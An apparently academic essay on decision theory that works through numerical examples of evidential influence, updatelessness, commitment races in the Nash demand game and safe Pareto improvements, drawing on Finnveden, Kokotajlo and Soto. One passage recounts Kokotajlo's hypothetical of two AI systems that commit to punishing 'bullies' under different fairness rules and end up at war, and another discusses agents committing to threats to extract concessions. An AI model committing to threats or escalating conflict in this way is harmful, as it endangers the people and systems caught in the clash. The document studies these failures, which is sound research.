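Oddly, they could both do at least as well by betting on the report. Suppose Alice pays if it is favourable and Bob pays if it is unfavourable. Alice now expects 0.9 × 0.1 × $3 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.17, while Bob still expects 25 cents. Finnveden suspects that this requires different priors and wouldn't survive if they merely had different evidence. (Disagreement about the correlations themselves is a problem for bargaining over the terms.)

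### Evidence that destroys influence

A report on similarity is useful because it can raise or lower a party's influence, while other evidence can only lower it. Suppose Alice has decided to help Carol, and then wonders whether Carol has any influence over her. If Alice takes her own decision as given, the probability that she helps is 1 whatever Carol does. If she had decided to refuse, it would be 0 whatever Carol does. In both cases Carol's choice doesn't change the probability, so Alice would conclude that Carol never has any influence and that there is no reason to help her.

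To see which evidence is safe, let e be a possible result, and let cₑ be Carol's influence over Alice after conditioning on it. The probability that Alice helps if Carol does is an average over the results, weighted by how likely each result is if Carol helps. The probability that Alice helps if Carol refuses is a similar average, weighted by how likely each result is if Carol refuses. If the two sets of weights are the same, subtracting one average from the other gives

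c = Σ P(e) · cₑ.

Carol's influence before the evidence then equals her average influence after it. The buttons meet this condition because her influence is equally likely to become 1 or 0, which averages to the original 0.5. Finnveden guesses that, if nobody predicts anybody, Alice can safely use any evidence except her own choice and its effects.

That assumption excludes both predictors and the test for Alice and Bob's hidden trait, because the test's result is correlated with what the parties do. A positive result has a probability of 0.9 if Alice pays and 0.1 if she refuses, so the two sets of weights differ. The trait isn't an effect of either party's choice, yet testing for it screened off one choice from the other and reduced an influence of 0.64 to zero.

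In practice, Alice can more safely learn whether Bob reasons as she does than what that reasoning recommends. Suppose there is an even chance that he runs her procedure. Finding out whether he does changes her influence from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, and the average stays at 0.5. But if she learns that the procedure recommends paying, she can predict her own choice, and her influence is zero whether or not he runs it.

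### Gathering evidence without a commitment

Alice may gather evidence before she decides whether to help other parties, without being able to commit in advance to what she will decide. Her later self will then help only parties who can influence that later self. Finnveden argues that Alice should buy evidence about who can influence her only if it is relevant to both selves, because her later self has no reason to act on evidence that concerns only her earlier self, and her earlier self doesn't want her to act on evidence that concerns only her later self.

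For example, Carol's influence over both the earlier and the later Alice may depend on whether Carol uses the same decision procedure as Alice. Checking this now is worthwhile because the later Alice will help Carol in the cases where the earlier Alice would want that, though the match doesn't have to be exact. The evidence may also be worth having if the two selves are linked to different parties with the same values.

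Information can also do harm because, as Finnveden points out, evidential reasoners can influence only what they haven't yet learned about. A party may also learn too much about its bargaining position, as one did from the result of the toss in the coin agreement.

According to Finnveden, an evidential reasoner without a commitment can therefore update safely if her correlations with others stay the same and she doesn't learn too much about her bargaining position. He adds that evidence about who most values Alice's help lets her direct it better, while evidence that only shifts bargaining power creates no new gains and makes risk-averse parties worse off. The parties might do best to fix everyone's bargaining power based on their present beliefs before investigating anything else, though he hasn't shown that this is optimal.

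### If somebody can predict

Prediction can reverse these results. Suppose the two agents can see each other, and an updateless agent pays only another updateless agent. Alice still can't influence which agent Bob deploys, but sending her own updateless agent is now worth 0.5 × ($10 − $1) = $4.50, and sending a defector is worth nothing. She should therefore deploy the updateless agent, for the same reason that a player might submit a program that others can read.

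A party can also benefit from checking its own influence. In Newcomb's problem, leaving the thousand dollars is evidence that the closed box contains a million. Suppose the predictor is equally likely to be 99% accurate or to guess by tossing a coin. Without more information, an evidential reasoner leaves the thousand dollars. If she could learn which kind of predictor she faced, she would still leave the money with an accurate predictor but take it with a guesser, so the information is worth $500 to her.

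In the circle, checking her own influence cost Alice money because Bob's matching policy was to check his influence over Carol and sometimes refuse to pay. The predictor has no such check to make, because it fills the box according to its forecast whether or not it influences anyone else.

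## Dividing a surplus when demands can clash

In most of the exchanges so far, a party chose whether to do its part in a plan. When two parties divide something, each also has to decide how much to ask for, and together they may ask for more than there is. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 to share. Each demands 3, 5 or 7 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Game theorists call this the Nash demand game.

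### How much correlation moderation needs

Suppose Bob's choice is independent of Alice's, and she thinks he will demand 3 with probability 0.7, 5 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.1. Her options are worth:

Demand 3: 3, because it is compatible with anything Bob demands

Demand 5: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

Demand 7: 0.7 × 7 = 4.9

She should demand 7. Now suppose that with probability r Bob makes the same demand as she does, and that he otherwise chooses independently with the same probabilities as before. Two demands of 5 are compatible, but two demands of 7 are not, so the values become:

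Demand 5: 5r + 4.5(1 − r) = 4.5 + 0.5r

Demand 7: 4.9(1 − r)

Demanding 5 is better if r is above 0.4/5.4, or about 0.074.

| Probability r that Bob matches her | Demand 5 | Demand 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
| 0.05 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| 0.10 | 4.55 | 4.41 |
| 0.20 | 4.60 | 3.92 |
| 0.50 | 4.75 | 2.45 |

Alice needs much less influence here than the one-third she needed in the $1-for-$3 exchange, because she gives up only 0.4 by being moderate if Bob chooses independently, whereas being greedy leaves her with nothing if he matches her choice. Participation-level and policy-level reasoning give the same results because she makes only one choice and has learned nothing relevant.

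The threshold depends on what Bob would do if he chose independently of Alice. If he demanded 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7, then without correlation Alice would expect 2.14 from demanding 5 and 3 from demanding either 3 or 7. She would then demand 5 only if r were above 0.3. At any smaller positive r, she would do best to demand 3, so a little correlation would lead her to demand less than an equal share.

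D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, examine a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which players demand a third, a half or two-thirds of a cake, and strategies that earn more become more common. If players meet at random, some populations evolve until everyone demands half. Others settle into a stable, even mix of players who demand a third and players who demand two-thirds.

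Skyrms then makes players more likely to meet others with the same strategy. If p(S) is the share of the population using strategy S, a player using S meets another with probability

p(S) + e · (1 − p(S)).

This has the same form as Alice's calculation, with e in place of r. When e is at least 0.2, nearly every mixed population ends up demanding half.

D'Arms and colleagues object that greedy players have no reason to seek each other out. In their model, when only the players who demanded half favoured their own kind, the mixture of greedy and modest players became a possible outcome again. About 67% more starting populations led to that mixture when greedy players also avoided one another.

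Alice can't choose whom she meets, but a similar objection applies to her beliefs, since Bob's demand might complement hers instead of matching it. If there is a 20% chance that he demands exactly what she leaves, the r she needs rises from 0.074 to 0.13. Complementary demands can arise without greed, as when two parties follow the same fair procedure and demand 7 and 3 because it gives more to whoever is hungrier.

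### Committing to a demand

Now suppose each party chooses a policy that can respond to the other's policy. A party that yields demands 3 if the other is committed to 7, and two parties that yield settle on 5 each. A committed party demands 7 regardless. If Alice thinks Bob will yield with probability y, her policies are worth:

Commit to 7: 7y

Yield: 5y + 3(1 − y) = 3 + 2y

She should commit if y, the probability that Bob yields, is above 0.6. At y = 0.8, committing is worth 5.6 and yielding 4.6. But if Bob also thinks she is more than 60% likely to yield, he commits too, and both get nothing.

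Kokotajlo describes this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* for agents who care only about the consequences of the options in front of them, not how those options arose. Such agents make threats when they expect others to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, so whoever commits first has a large advantage.

In Kokotajlo's sense, a party commits "first" if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, whichever came earlier in time. Two parties who have never met can therefore race to commit, because either might discover the other's commitment just by thinking about the other, and would then yield to it. Both would gain if they learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

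Correlation makes commitment less attractive. Suppose Bob makes the same choice as Alice with probability r, and otherwise chooses independently, yielding with probability 0.8. Committing is then worth 5.6(1 − r) to Alice, and yielding is worth 4.6 + 0.4r, so she should yield if r is above one-sixth. This threshold is higher than it was when neither could respond, because if Bob chooses independently, committing is now worth 1 more to her than yielding, compared with 0.4 more before.

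Parties who only want to be fair can still clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but one uses the Nash bargaining solution to decide which demands are excessive and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and they eventually meet and go to war. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a surplus of 10, and Alice can use at most 6 of it while Bob can use all of it. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the surplus in proportion to the most each could get, so Alice gets 3.75 and Bob gets 6.25. If Alice insists on 5 and Bob insists on 6.25, their demands total 11.25, so they get nothing.

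Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this in time to make better commitments, because the pressure to commit early may lead them to act before they have done the thinking that would reveal the danger. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and he is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything.

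### Whether updatelessness prevents the clash

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that superintelligent agents won't avoid incompatible demands just by being updateless. Suppose Alice judges policies by a prior that gives Bob a 0.8 probability of yielding, and then sees that he has committed to demanding 7. A participation-level reasoner would demand 3 and get it. An updateless Alice still demands 7 and gets nothing, because under her prior, the expected gain from committing to 7 when Bob yields outweighs the expected loss when he doesn't.

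If her prior is accurate, she does well on average. But if only 30% of parties yield, committing is worth 2.1 and yielding is worth 3.6. Each clash is then evidence that her prior was wrong, but she keeps demanding 7 because she chose her policy using that prior.

Yudkowsky objects in the discussion that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning, because it responds to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the past self still has to decide which information its later acts should depend on. He argues that no rule for deciding this works for every prior.

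Suppose Alice's figure of 0.8 is an average. She is 80% confident that 95% of parties yield, and 20% confident that only 20% do. A survey will tell her which is true. If she commits in the first case and yields in the second, she can expect

0.8 × 7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × (3 + 2 × 0.2) = 6.0.

This is better than the 5.6 she expects from committing regardless, so an updateless Alice would use the survey. But she may fear that some parties will notice that she sometimes yields, and will commit in response. If this reduced the 95% to 85%, she would expect only 5.44 from using the survey, so she would ignore it. If her fear is mistaken, ignoring the survey loses her 0.4 on average. Evidence that it is mistaken will help her only if she has already decided to let her policy depend on such evidence.

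Soto argues that if she learned everything and then decided what to use, that decision would depend on everything she had learned, so others could still take advantage of it.

One reader suggested updating on the results of one's own calculations but not on observations. Nobody would then have a reason to avoid thinking. The reader accepted that such an agent would do worse in some cases, such as when a digit of π replaces a coin flip. Soto doubts there is a sharp distinction between calculation and observation, and he sees no guarantee that other agents would respect it if they could gain by ignoring it.

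Another reader thought the trouble came from game theory, because no decision theory can reduce a multiplayer game to a single-player problem. Soto largely agrees, and the demand game supports this view. A participation-level reasoner who sees Bob's commitment always gets at least 3, but if Bob knows how she reasons, he will always demand 7. Soto suggests that agents who update might survive longer by avoiding ruinous conflicts, or might lose most of their resources to agents who exploit them.

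Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get more than their share. Soto compares this to trying to beat a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve.

### Rewarding fair counterparts

One reader proposed a policy between yielding and all-out resistance. Alice first tries to coordinate on a division she considers fair. If Bob insists on more, she holds out just often enough that he would have done better to accept the fair division.

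Suppose she considers 5 each fair and Bob has committed to 7. If she demands 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise holds out, he gets 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 on average, slightly less than the 5 he could have had. She gets 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, so to discourage him she gives up 0.9 of the 3 she would get by always yielding.

The new policy is better for Alice than always yielding only if enough parties respond to it. Suppose everyone would demand 7 if she always yielded, but a share z would settle for 5 if she adopted the new policy. The policy is then worth 5z + 2.1(1 − z), which is more than 3 if z is above about 0.31. The two methods again lead to different choices once Bob has committed to 7. A participation-level reasoner takes the 3, while a policy-level reasoner may refuse it because of what her policy achieves with other parties. She needs no evidential link to those parties if they can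 all read each other's policies.

This approach also reduces the damage when the parties disagree about fairness. In the earlier example, Alice thought Bob should get 5 and he insisted on 6.25. If she accepts his terms with probability 0.78, on average he gets about 4.88 and she gets about 2.93. If neither gave way, both would get nothing.

Soto asks why Alice would want to hold out after learning that Bob has committed, unless she values fairness for its own sake. He also asks why her policy should persuade Bob to accept her idea of fairness, when Bob might instead adopt a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his. Whether Alice benefits from holding out therefore depends on what each expects of the other, which again depends on their priors.

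Parties can also change what happens when their demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes one that leaves no party worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. In the demand game, two parties committed to demanding 7 would then get at least 3 each instead of nothing.

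But if they expect this protection, they may become more willing to commit. Suppose a clash gives each party exactly 3. Committing is then worth 7y + 3(1 − y) = 3 + 4y, which is better than yielding if there is any chance that Bob will yield. Both would commit and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had yielded. The protection therefore has to work without encouraging parties to demand more. CLR's result also depends on assumptions that its researchers want to relax or understand better. One open question is whether such arrangements are harder to establish once one party has moved first. If they are, the parties may need to adopt them before making other commitments.

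### Whether influence has a true value

Alice's estimates of r and c have determined the outcome in many of these cases. Soto argues that such estimates are subjective in a way that ordinary predictions aren't, because part of each estimate is never tested.

Suppose Alice and a friend both think Bob will pay with probability 0.8 if Alice pays. If she refuses, Alice thinks he will pay with probability 0.3, while her friend thinks the probability is 0.7. By Alice's estimates, her influence is 0.5 and joining the $1-for-$3 exchange gains her an expected $0.50. By her friend's estimates, Alice's influence is 0.1 and joining loses her an expected $0.70. If she pays, they will learn whether Bob also pays, but they will never learn what he would have done if she had refused.

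If Alice and Bob are deterministic programs that will both pay, asking what Bob's program would do if Alice's refused means supposing something mathematically impossible. Ordinary predictions about unrealised cases are often easier to settle. For example, we can calculate what would follow from a different law of physics. Soto doubts that there is one correct way to reason from an impossible supposition. Reasoners rely on rules of thumb that have worked on questions they could check, but two sets of rules may agree on all of those questions and still disagree on the ones that can't be checked.

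The disagreement can persist. In one of his examples, Alice decides against making a commitment because she predicts that Bob would respond badly, when he would in fact have welcomed it. Neither learns that they missed an opportunity, so neither has a reason to change how they make predictions.

Talking may not help, because a message is also evidence that the parties have to interpret. If Alice says "If you say coconut, I will cooperate", Bob still has to judge whether she would cooperate if he said it.

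Alice could sometimes act at random to see what happens. Soto thinks this might help, but it could also disrupt cooperation that already works. And if the correlation comes from similar reasoning, refusing because of a die roll won't show Alice what Bob would do if her reasoning had led her to refuse.

Ordinary people can look at records of similar pairs, in which some members pay and others refuse, but distant civilisations have no such records of each other. Even so, Soto is mildly optimistic that advanced agents will develop similar ways of estimating correlations. Leaving commitment races aside, he estimates about a 20% chance that superintelligences trying to coordinate will fail for this reason.

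### A coalition that disagrees about its influence

Soto also considers two evidential reasoners who must act together but disagree about how much evidence their joint act provides about a third party. In his example, a group of people who want more human happiness consider spending a little on paperclips, which might be evidence that a distant AI devoted to paperclips will spend a little on human happiness. Some think the evidence is strong, and others think it is weak.

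Suppose Alice and her partner Dan can together pay $1, and that Carol's help would be worth $3 to them. Alice thinks Carol will help with probability 0.9 if they pay and 0.3 if they don't. Dan puts these at 0.5 and 0.4. Their influence is 0.6 by Alice's estimates, so paying gains them an expected $0.80. It is only 0.1 by Dan's, so paying loses them an expected $0.70. Soto assumes that Carol is too complex for them to work out what she will do, because they would have no influence if they could.

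They could look for another act whose value they agree on. Soto mentions this option but considers it a way of dodging the question.

They could also combine their estimates. A simple average gives an influence of 0.35, so they gain $0.05 by paying. If they give Dan's estimate twice as much weight as Alice's, the influence is about 0.27 and they lose $0.20 by paying. They should pay only if Alice's estimate gets more than about 47% of the weight, so they need some basis for choosing the weights. They might also combine the considerations behind the estimates, such as the groups of similar agents each had in mind.

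Soto favours going further and comparing the rules of thumb that produced the estimates. Alice and Dan can't check either estimate directly, but they can test their rules on many other questions whose answers they can find out, and give more weight to the rules that do best. He describes this in terms of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements through a market in which simple programs place bets. Alice and Dan would each have such a market and would pool the most successful programs.

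Traders that did well in one market might have done so only because their competitors were weak. A more thorough method would put all the traders in a single market from the start and let them learn from everything that either Alice or Dan had observed, but this would take much more computation. Soto thinks the simpler method might do almost as well if Alice and Dan had specialised in different kinds of question.

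Both methods assume that rules which succeed on questions with known answers will also succeed on questions about correlation, but nothing guarantees this. The best rules may also draw on so much experience that they already reveal what Carol will do, or that one of the two cases is impossible, which would make them useless for estimating influence. Soto accepts that his solution would be hard to implement, but thinks it is philosophically the best available.

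One reader asked how it would apply to two near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma who disagree about their correlation. Soto replied that this case is more complicated because Alice's question, how her act bears on Bob's, differs from Bob's question, how his act bears on hers. Another reader suggested that parties could create correlations instead of estimating them, by letting a third procedure influence both their actions. They would still have to settle on the same procedure, and each would need some reason to think the other was following it.

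### Calculating with a disputed influence

If Soto is right, a party calculates its expected gain, cg − l, from a judgement of c that it may never be able to check. The formula still applies, but the result is only as reliable as that judgement. In the $1-for-$3 exchange, changing c by 0.1 changes the expected gain by $0.30.

Alice can be more certain of her decision than of the size of her gain. If every estimate of r she finds reasonable lies between 0.4 and 0.7, she expects to gain between $0.20 and $1.10, so she should join. If her estimates range from 0.1 to 0.6, some are below the threshold of one-third, and her decision depends on how she weighs them. In the demand game with the original probabilities, she could be much less certain about r and still know what to do, because even r = 0.1 is enough for her to demand 5.

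Bargains over terms are more fragile because each party relies on its own estimate of its influence. In the exchange where Alice paid $1 to give Bob $5, any transfer between $2 and $2.50 was acceptable if both put their influence at 0.5. If Bob puts his at 0.4, he gains only from transfers below $2, while Alice gains only from transfers above $2, so no transfer is acceptable to both. They may have no way to settle which estimate of Bob's influence is right.

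Policy-level reasoning doesn't avoid the problem, because the value of a policy also depends on what others would have done if the party had adopted a different one. In the demand game, Alice has three possible demands, but if she can first see Bob's demand, she has 27 policies for responding to it. She will adopt only one, so her beliefs about how Bob would have responded to the other 26 will remain untested.
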